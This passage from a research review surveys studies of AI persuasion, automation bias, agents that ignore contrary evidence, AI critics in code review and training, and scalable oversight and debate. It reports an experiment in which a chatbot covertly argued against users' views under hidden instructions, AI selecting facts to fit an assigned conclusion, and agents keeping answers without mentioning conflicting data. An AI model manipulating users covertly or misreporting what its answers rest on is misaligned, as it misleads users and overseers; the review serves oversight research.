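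But even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations under the instruction, belief in the theories rose by about 5 points. The model could still present suspicious-looking facts without the context that explained them. This is the same kind of selection as in the number task, except that here the AI chose facts to fit its assigned conclusion instead of the user's guess.

### How far AI can move opinion

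*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that, in conversations about British policy, AI changed people's opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters, four of them world champions, had prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

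The AI's advantage over the debaters came largely from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, as the share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that the other party had lied or made things up.

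Five to ten months later, the shift AI had produced was down from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift human persuaders had produced was no longer detectable. The effects of the 2024 conspiracy dialogues may have lasted better because the dialogues addressed people's own reasons, but their follow-up came much sooner, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

All these participants had agreed to a conversation about the subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. The researchers built a chatbot platform and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The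 other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them finished with one conversation where an AI openly argued against their position.

That single open conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, which could be chance. On a broader three-question scale, the effects were 0.36 standard deviations for the open conversation and 0.034 for the covert persuasion.

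Lack of exposure explains part of the difference. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the subject of basic income, although the researchers had added features to encourage conversations about the economy. But even among those who received a covert argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations. The arguments were brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Many also came weeks before the final survey, while the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. Timing is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the covert effect was still less than a third of the open effect among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours.

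An advisor with important contrary evidence should therefore not rely on a passing remark in a conversation about something else. The open conversation worked even though participants rated it far more biased and far more intent on persuading them than a neutral chat. People in the covert persuasion group were also slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot or to recommend it.

### Telling informing from persuading

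A persuader starts with a conclusion and picks evidence that supports it, while someone who wants to inform picks evidence by a rule that doesn't depend on the conclusion. Users can't see how a chatbot picks its evidence, but researchers can test for it.

One way to test a chatbot for sycophancy is to ask it the same question twice, as users with opposite views. Conlon and Schwardmann's 60 opening messages are already paired this way, with one for each leaning in each of 30 tasks. An impartial advisor would give both users much the same facts, though it might spend longer on the ones each had overlooked. However, a chatbot that pushes everybody towards the same conclusion would also pass this test.

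Identifying that chatbot requires testing it on both true and false claims. Suppose 100 people are unsure about a false theory and another 100 are unsure about a true one. A chatbot that lowers belief by 12 points in both groups makes the first group more accurate and the second less accurate by the same amount. A chatbot that lowers belief in the false theory and raises it in the true one makes both groups more accurate. The conspiracy experiments can't distinguish between these chatbots, because hardly any of the theories were true. Researchers could run the same dialogues on real conspiracies that sound implausible, such as the CIA's secret drug experiments in the 1950s and 1960s.

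Costello and colleagues also tested whether new beliefs survive correction. After the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, they told participants that it had misled them and rebutted its false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. In the experiment with newer models, corrections did not reduce the effect of debunking. Beliefs based on good evidence therefore held up better than those that were not.

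Warning people is a weaker safeguard. Knowing that the AI was meant to change their minds did not stop believers from being persuaded by its evidence, and it might not protect them from misleading evidence either. Correcting false claims does not correct a wrong impression built from true ones. For that, the advisor would have to supply the facts it had left out, just as people in the number task got the missing information from random sequences.

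## Evidence that contradicts the AI's own conclusion

A chatbot that leaves out facts misleads people who can't learn them any other way. In many jobs, though, users can see the contrary evidence themselves, as when a patient recovers after an AI predicted that treatment would do little. A user prone to automation bias may still overlook this evidence, and the AI may overlook it too, in which case it can't warn the user.

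### Doctors whose patients contradicted the AI

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would learn from patients' outcomes that an AI was wrong. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and could give them a drug still under development. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. The physician saw the label, decided whether to treat, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless because both groups responded to the drug the same way.

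In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. Physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
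|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians rated the drug about 20 points higher for patients with the favourable label, and they thought a useless drug worked fairly well. In the first experiment, neither their attitude to AI nor their view of this AI's reliability detectably affected whom they treated.

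Following the labels also distorted the evidence physicians saw. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, a physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 "less sensitive" ones. About 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would then recover. This gap arises only because more of the first group got the drug, but it seems to confirm the labels. Among treated patients, 70% would recover in both groups (about 19 of 27 and 12 of 17), but physicians had to make this comparison from memory. Those who treated more of the "less sensitive" patients also rated the drug higher for them, as one would expect if the labels misled physicians partly by limiting what they saw.

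The ratings of the useless drug may have another cause. For "highly sensitive" patients, the ratings averaged 67.6, close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have judged the drug by how often treated patients got better, without considering how many would have recovered anyway. They left only six or seven of those patients untreated, so they had little to compare with.

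The task was much simpler than real practice. Physicians had no patient histories and did not know whether anyone had validated the AI. The experiment also had no group without labels. An earlier version gave similar results with laypeople and labels not attributed to an AI, so people may trust labels from any source too much. A program could help by doing the comparison itself and showing the recovery rates of treated patients with each label as results came in, but Vinas and colleagues did not test such a display.

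### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning is easier to add than a new display. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to classify images of tissue as diseased or healthy according to whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI advised them on the first 60 images. It was wrong about 10 of them, all of the same type, in which one colour outnumbered the other by 60 to 40. Participants then classified 25 more images without advice. The table shows how often they misjudged the type of image that the AI had got wrong. The figures for the second experiment average its two versions.

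| | While the AI advised | Afterwards, without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (175 students)** | | |
| Told that 20% of the advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Told that 80% of the advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| Told nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| **Experiment 2 (198 people)** | | |
| Told that AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| No warning | 30% | 28% |
| **Experiment 3 (243 people)** | | |
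| Told that AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Never had AI advice | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments suggest that warnings help. Stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate might help more, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the third experiment, the warning made no significant difference while the AI was advising, and both groups with advice did far worse than people working alone.

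Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still reduced the number of mistakes people carried over once the AI was gone. They base this on the finding that unwarned participants differed significantly from those who had never had advice, while warned participants did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence.

The warning did not seem to make people reject good advice. In the third experiment, the AI was right about another difficult type of image. People misjudged these images 13% of the time when working alone, 5% with AI advice and a warning, and 3% with AI advice but no warning.

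Many participants already knew the information in the warning. More than 80% of those who received AI advice in the third experiment said they had noticed errors, and on average they put the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. But people can know an AI's error rate without knowing which of its answers are wrong. This may also be why an accuracy figure made little difference to people judging ages from photographs. With a warning only on the type of image the AI got wrong, people would have known when to look more carefully.

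### AI agents that ignore their own evidence

An advisor can give such a specific warning only if it takes account of evidence against its answer. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026) examined whether AI research agents do this. In these programs, a language model plans and carries out experiments or calculations. The study covered more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains, with tasks such as identifying the ions in a solution or working out a hidden circuit from measurements.

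The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all released in 2024 or 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones. The researchers analysed a sample of traces, which are written records of an agent's reasoning, actions and results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the tested models, labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, belief updates and so on, and marked the connections between them. On 25 traces that experts also labelled, it agreed with them 95.7% of the time.

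| What happened in the trace | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered evidence and did not use it | 68% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| The agent used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

These are percentages of traces, not of evidence, so a trace counts toward the 68% if the agent left even one result unused. The 71% includes some traces where no update was needed because the agent's first idea was right. Some traces may not have contained any refutations, so the 26% does not mean that agents ignored three-quarters of refutations. Still, agents left evidence unused in 60% of traces even on the tasks that depended most on forming and testing hypotheses.

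Ríos-García and colleagues argue that developers must change how they train models, because better software around the model won't solve the problem. In their analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice between two common agent frameworks accounted for only 1.5%. But neither of these general-purpose frameworks was designed to make an agent revise its beliefs, so the result is weak evidence about software built for that purpose.

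### Noticing without acting

Newer models have a related problem. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 and three Claude models, including Opus 5.5, on 18 questions about single-cell data. They edited the data behind each question to make one version that left the evidence for the correct answer intact, one that removed it, and one that reversed it so that the data supported a different option. They used a statistical check to confirm that each edit had worked.

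The Claude agents answered 95% of questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data at all, so they could usually rely on what they had learned in training. When the evidence was missing, they reported in only 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. One agent, asked which gene identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, noted that PECAM1 was not in the dataset, then chose it as the only option left.

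When the data pointed to a different option, the Claude agents switched to it in 61% of runs and kept their original answer in 30%. They met the full standard only 41% of the time. The standard required them to answer correctly with the original data, react when the evidence disappeared, and follow the evidence when it pointed the other way.

Keeping the original answer can be reasonable, since an agent that knows PECAM1 is a standard marker has grounds to doubt a dataset that suggests otherwise. But agents followed the data only slightly more often, in 67% of runs, when the reversal looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in cell-type proportions. Most agents that kept their answer also never mentioned a conflict, so a user would have seen an answer that appeared to come from the data and had no reason to question it.

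Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with codes in ten of the questions. The share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, while accuracy on the original data barely changed. The agents were therefore able to analyse the data, but their prior knowledge often outweighed the result. An advisor could check for this by repeating an analysis with the names hidden, and tell the user if the answer changes.

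When evidence was missing, letting agents answer that the data were insufficient more than halved the credit they earned for the original answer, and it did not reduce their accuracy on intact data. This option did not help with reversed evidence, where the data did support an answer. For reversed evidence, the agents' separate reports on whether the data supported their answer were more useful. Agents that kept the original answer claimed full support in only 13% of runs, compared with 84% for those that followed the data. The warning a user needed was often in these reports but missing from the final answer.

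### Dropping an answer that still holds

A model can also give up an answer too easily. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested ten fairly small models with publicly available weights, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B. In one task, the model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose candidate B has both priority and the highest score. If the user then withdraws the statement that B has priority, B is still the right choice because of the score.

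The models answered correctly in 46.7% of cases where withdrawing a reason left the right answer unchanged, compared with 93.1% of cases where it changed the right answer. They often treated the loss of one reason as proof that the conclusion was wrong. A test that included only cases requiring a change would have missed this error.

Having models write a short explanation before answering raised accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5% when withdrawing a reason should have left the answer the same. It barely affected accuracy when the answer should have changed. Telling models to review the remaining evidence added only 3.2 percentage points on average across four tasks. Further training on examples helped much more, but mostly on the kind of task the examples came from. Larger current models may do better. Developers can test them the same way, by withdrawing both reasons that affect the answer and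 reasons that don't.

### Recording what changed each belief

Both kinds of mistake are easier to find if the agent has to say what it believes and why. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), current AI research systems usually judge hypotheses by task-specific rules of thumb or experimental scores instead of updating probabilities. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, propose a protocol that makes an agent record its probabilities:

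1. The agent registers a hypothesis, a prediction that a test could check, and a starting probability with a reason.
2. It runs a test and attaches the result to the hypothesis, marked as supporting, refuting or inconclusive.
3. It certifies that the result is trustworthy. If it doesn't, the software keeps the result on record but won't let the probability change.
4. It states a new probability and explains the change.
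5. It can declare the hypothesis supported only at 80% or above, and refuted only at 20% or below. It can shelve a hypothesis it can't test further, with a reason.

The software never overwrites or deletes an entry, so a reader can trace any conclusion back to its evidence. In one example, a hypothesis fell from 35% to 16%. By Bayes' rule, that drop implies the evidence was about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. The reader can judge whether the test was that informative. This check is useful because the agent chooses the probabilities itself instead of having the software calculate them.

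Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol on questions about why certain materials form particular crystal structures. On one question, they compared three runs of an agent using the protocol with three runs of an ordinary planning agent, both based on GPT-5.5. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief, while the protocol agent usually updated its beliefs after recording evidence. But only the protocol agent had a tool for recording beliefs, so the comparison mainly shows that it used the tool and does not show that its conclusions were more accurate.

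Every hypothesis in which the agent initially had more than 70% confidence ended up supported. The agent may have been confident only when it had good reason, or it may have tested the hypotheses it favoured too leniently. It also certified its own evidence, so it could have excluded results that contradicted its hypotheses. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest having automatic checks or an independent auditor certify the evidence instead.

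Other software can build a record for agents that don't keep one. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) turns the log of an agent's session into a graph that connects each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it, so a reviewer can see which checks support a conclusion. However, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such systems, found no benchmark that tests the complete chain from source to conclusion.

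### Listing possible mistakes before checking

A record shows what an agent did with the evidence it found, but the agent may have looked only for support. Suppose a user asks an agent to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent can confirm the amount and the guest list and still charge someone who cancelled by message. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, use this example to explain a procedure that makes agents look for evidence against a planned action:

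1. Before doing anything that would change the user's data, the agent states what the action should achieve.
2. It lists specific ways the action could be wrong, each tied to a part of the plan. For example, the guest list might be out of date.
3. Only then does it look for evidence, without changing anything, and mark each item as confirmed, dismissed or unresolved.
4. If it confirms any item, it drops the action and drafts another. Otherwise it goes ahead.

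Oh and colleagues tested this on 417 difficult tasks in simulated apps, using the model Qwen3.5-27B. The agent completed 84.7% of tasks with the procedure and 58.4% without it. A rival method, which checks whether the conditions for an action hold, reached 63.5% in their version and 69.8% in its developers' own tests. A further comparison, with the model's extended reasoning switched off, separated two parts of the procedure:

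| Tasks completed | List fixed before checking | No fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks how the action could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Agent asks what must be true for it to be right | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking an agent how its action could be wrong helped only when it had to finalize its list of possible problems before checking any of them. An agent that comes up with doubts while checking may raise only those it expects to dismiss. For a similar reason, scientists register their hypotheses before collecting data.

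The agent also objected more often in tasks it went on to fail. It rejected its own final step in 20.7% of those tasks and 2.9% of the ones it completed. The rival method showed a slight opposite pattern, rejecting the final step in 1.8% of failed tasks and 4.1% of successful ones. But on three of the four models tested, the new procedure cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much as an agent with no checks. It also rejected 54.4% of all the actions it examined, and a user who had to read every objection would soon suffer from alert fatigue.

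Agents can also predict the results of experiments before running them. *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent maintains several rival causal explanations and chooses an experiment on which they disagree. The agent records what each explanation predicts, runs the experiment and revises the explanations that failed. It then discards any revision that conflicts with earlier results. On a test of discovering unfamiliar physical laws, GPT-5.5 succeeded on the first attempt 56.4% of the time with this system and 7.3% with an ordinary agent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recording predictions. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes a similar system that narrows or retires an agent's rules when later evidence contradicts them. Large gains from this kind of software count against the view that only retraining the model can help.

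### What an advisor should show its user

The advisor can do most of this checking in the background, but it should show the user the strongest evidence against its answer. The third warning experiment suggests that a general reminder that AI makes mistakes is a poor substitute. The advisor could pick the possible mistake on its list that would do the most damage if true, and report what it found when it checked. It should give the most prominence to any serious doubt it could not resolve. Oh and colleagues suggest asking the user about doubts that keep recurring, because these may mean that the request was ambiguous. The advisor should also explain how far the evidence lowers its confidence, since just showing a conflict changed nothing in the car-price experiment.

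The advisor should say in advance what would change its answer. In the physicians' task, it could have stated that its labels would be wrong if treated patients in both groups recovered equally often, then tracked and shown the recovery rates. Physicians could then have watched one specific comparison instead of trying to remember 60 separate outcomes. Setting a threshold beforehand would also make it harder to explain away contrary results one by one, as happened with the signs before the October 2023 attack.

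Sometimes the advisor should say that it does not know. When asked about endothelial cells, the agent could have explained that PECAM1 is the usual marker but was not in the dataset, so its answer came from general knowledge. When data contradict what a model learned in training, the advisor could give both answers and say which it trusts more and why. Developers would have to reward this behaviour. In Zhang and Li's tests of reversed evidence, the benchmark nearly nine times out of ten gave a higher score to an agent that ignored the data than to one that followed them.

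None of these studies of agent designs measured whether people make better decisions when they see this information. An advisor that chooses the evidence against its own conclusion could pick a weak objection and seem more thorough than it is. A second model could look for a stronger objection.

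## AI critiques and two-sided arguments for people checking an answer

A second model may find a stronger objection to an AI's answer, but a person still has to decide whether the objection is sound, which is hard if they know less about the subject than either model. Researchers on scalable oversight look for methods that let people or weaker models judge the work of more capable AI systems. This is harder when the AI is usually right. If it is right 75% of the time, someone who accepts every answer is also right 75% of the time and never catches an error. To do better than that, a person has to reject more wrong answers than right ones.

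Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested two simple kinds of help with this.

### Reading the case for both answers

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each option, questioned a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then gave final probabilities. They knew that the chatbot was right most of the time. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Before the chat, half the participants read an AI-written argument for each option, which made them consider the opposite without having to imagine it.

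| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Participants before any help | 55% |
| After the chat | 69% |
| After both arguments and the chat | 73% |
| Accepting the model's direct answer every time | 75% |

The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, and neither did better than someone who just accepted the model's answers. A £6 bonus offered to some participants for good questioning strategies had no detectable effect.

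The arguments did help on questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. They also made people defer less to the model. On average, participants who only chatted multiplied the odds they gave the model's answer by about five, while those who also read the arguments multiplied them by about three. This drop in deference was not clearly larger when the model was wrong than when it was right, so the arguments may have made people warier without making them better at spotting errors. The arguments did not noticeably reduce accuracy when the model was right, but they made people less sure of the model's answers, which were usually correct.

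Across both groups, participants gave the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong. In 20 of these cases, the chatbot supported the right answer. In 40, participants caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Questioning therefore exposed about one in five of the model's 192 wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would work less well on a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

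### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

The second experiment gave people internet access and more time. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions from the same fields over several weeks. They read an answer and its reasoning from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up to check its answer. The freelancers who received suggestions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the rest. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help a non-expert, so better suggestions might have made a difference.

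After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers than just after reading them, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose more for right answers, so they learned something, but good research should lower people's average confidence in wrong answers. Suppose an AI that is right 75% of the time supports each answer with five claims. All five are true if the answer is right, and one is false if the answer is wrong. If someone checks one claim at random and finds it true, their confidence in the answer should rise from 75% to 79%. If they find it false, their confidence should drop to zero. When the answer is wrong, they will find the false claim one time in five, so their average confidence in wrong answers should fall to about 63%.

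Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it, which would be confirmation bias. The rise in confidence persisted among later participants, who earned $15 for almost every correct answer. Alternatively, participants may have trusted GPT-4 too little at first, or found websites that made the same mistakes. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answers were right 73% of the time, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers in the main experiment. But this group was very small and was not randomly assigned.

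### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

An influential earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered multiple-choice questions with an unreliable chatbot. Some questions came from specialised exams. Others were about a 5,000-word story, and people had five minutes to skim it and answer.

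| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, depending on the prompt | 57–66% | 59–67% |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |

Participants thought it helped to ask about each option separately and to restart the conversation so that the chatbot would not defend its earlier mistakes. However, the results came from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one person from each task who did better working alone than the chatbot did. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which real overseers cannot do.

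Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people tended to be less accurate on the exam questions when they questioned the chatbot for longer. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they did not. In a second dataset, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The researchers suggest that a simple rule explains much of the benefit: answer the question yourself if you know the answer, and otherwise defer to the chatbot.

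The rule could produce gains as large as those on the exam questions. Suppose someone knows the answers to 43 of 100 questions and guesses the rest from four options, getting about 14 of them right. They score 57 alone. A chatbot that is right 57% of the time, whatever the question, also scores 57. If the person answers the 43 questions they know and copies the chatbot on the other 57, they get about 32 of those right and score 75. These scores nearly match the results in the table, and the person reaches them without evaluating any arguments.

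The same rule fails with a better model. Suppose the model gets 95 questions right, including all 43 that the person knows. Its five errors are then all on questions where the person defers, so the person catches none of them. Together they score 95, the same as the model alone.

The evidence that people followed this rule is indirect, because hard questions would lead to longer conversations and more mistakes even if the questioning helped. The researchers also found no link between the length of a conversation and accuracy on the story questions, where people could search the text for what the chatbot told them. They stress that their disappointing results apply only to the simple methods they tested.

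### Which errors people catch

Checking should be easier when the evidence is on the same screen as the AI's answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so that they could plant errors. Participants saw each figure with its source table and accepted or rejected the figure. Each person checked ten figures. The results below cover the last seven, four of which were wrong.

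| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt figure, such as one with two digits confused | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or emissions category | about 77% |
| Figure that broke the task's rules on what to count | 31% |

People caught most errors that they could find by comparing numbers, but missed most of those that required them to understand the rules, even though the rules were on the screen. They also rejected correct figures because they didn't understand the rules. To see that one figure was correct, they had to distinguish between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and just 21% judged it correctly.

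Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the other half could reject it with a click. The extra work made people reject fewer figures, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other half, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment.

Beck and colleagues found that people who had expressed doubts about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. This is weak support for hiring sceptics, because more than half of the figures were wrong. If an AI were right 95% of the time, equally sceptical people would mostly be doubting correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures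 were all right or all wrong, so there was no sign that early errors made people more careful.

### Training models to point out flaws

A critique is a written account of the flaws in an answer. It can explain a rule to someone who does not understand it, which might help them catch an error they would otherwise miss. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to write critiques of summaries, using examples written by people. Reviewers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone, and 50% more of the flaws that people had deliberately hidden in misleading summaries. The models seemed able to recognise some flawed answers without being able to explain what was wrong with them, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

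Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to review code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and then rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings. Because the raters knew what a good critique should mention, they were less likely to reward one that merely sounded thorough.

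CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than paid reviewers, who typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The researchers also tried it on answers, mostly not involving code, that a reviewer had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating, though they did not accept most of its objections. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because CriticGPT had picked out the answers in the first group and its critiques might have misled some reviewers.

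The critics' main weakness was that they invented bugs and complained about trivial matters far more often than people did. Training reduced this problem but did not remove it. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. Suppose 10 of 100 programs have a serious bug. A cautious critic makes two comments on each program and catches six of the bugs, while a thorough one makes six comments on each and catches eight. Reviewers would have to read 400 more comments to find two more bugs, and might stop reading carefully long before the end.

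McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by giving longer critiques a larger or smaller bonus when choosing among several drafts, but they did not know which setting was best. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts often deleted comments and seldom added any. Their final critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems.

People may accept an AI's critique too readily. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. An AI critic could therefore quote the faulty passage and the rule it breaks, so that the reader can compare the two.

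### Critics in everyday code review

Many software teams now routinely use AI critics that comment on proposed code changes, and a developer decides what to do about each comment. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 such comments in 341 public projects. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. But developers can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything, so these rates don't measure how often the critics were right. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), which used a stricter measure and a different set of tools, found that developers changed the code after 60% of valid comments from people but only 0.9% to 19.2% of valid comments from AI, depending on the tool.

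Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions in which a developer had replied to a comment but left it unresolved. In 112 of them, the developer explained that the code was deliberately written that way, often for reasons the critic could not have seen. In 67, the comment was wrong, and four of these comments described problems the critic had made up. In another 114, the developer had accepted the comment but not closed it. About 93% of unresolved comments received no reply, so developers' reasons for ignoring most of them are unknown.

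A critic could avoid some of these errors if it had more information about the project. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers blamed incorrect comments on missing project knowledge that was not written down, and 28% blamed missing context from code or documents outside the proposed change. More than half gave the critic instructions specific to their project or team, and a quarter used feedback from human reviewers to update its instructions or background material.

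OpenAI chose to have its code critic make fewer, more reliable comments, even if it missed more bugs. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI did this to limit false alarms and keep developers' trust, and its developers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments. Trębacz reports in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the critic reviews every proposed change inside OpenAI and that 80% of reactions to it are positive, but warns that developers may rely on it too much. A critic that comments only when confident makes this risk worse if developers take a lack of comments as approval. It could reduce the risk by listing what it did not check.

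### Critics that help decide what a model learns

Developers also use AI judges in training, rewarding a model for answers the judge labels right. If the judge approves wrong answers, the model learns to produce more of them.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic makes these labels more accurate. In each of five pairs of models, the stronger model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles and defended its answers, and the weaker model judged whether they were right. In a form of debate, the stronger model also acted as a separate critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer.

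With three of the pairs, adding the critic lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. The judge rejected right answers about as often as before, so it had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more likely to reject answers. With the other two pairs, the critic made no significant difference.

Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Among the correct decisions reviewed in one of these pairs, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. A single critique was enough to provide the benefit, and further exchanges between the two sides changed few decisions.

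Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful ones also contained the most capable models. The researchers did not train a model on the improved labels, and all their judges were AIs. An organisation that relies on human reviewers could test for the same two conditions by planting known errors in the work they review, as McAleese and colleagues did. It could also plant false objections in some of the critiques. Reviewers who catch more of the errors but also accept the false objections are trusting the critic without checking it.

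## Debate between AIs before judges who already hold a view

Someone who reads an AI's critique has to decide alone whether the critique is right. In debate, a second AI answers the critic, and each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Most early tests of debate used questions on which the judges had no opinion. Two newer studies used judges who already held a view, including many whose view was wrong.

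### How debate is meant to work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described debate as a game in which two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which AI gave the most useful true information. Only one can win, so neither gains by leaving the other's false statements unchallenged.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two AIs debate where someone should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport problem or already know about the expedited service.

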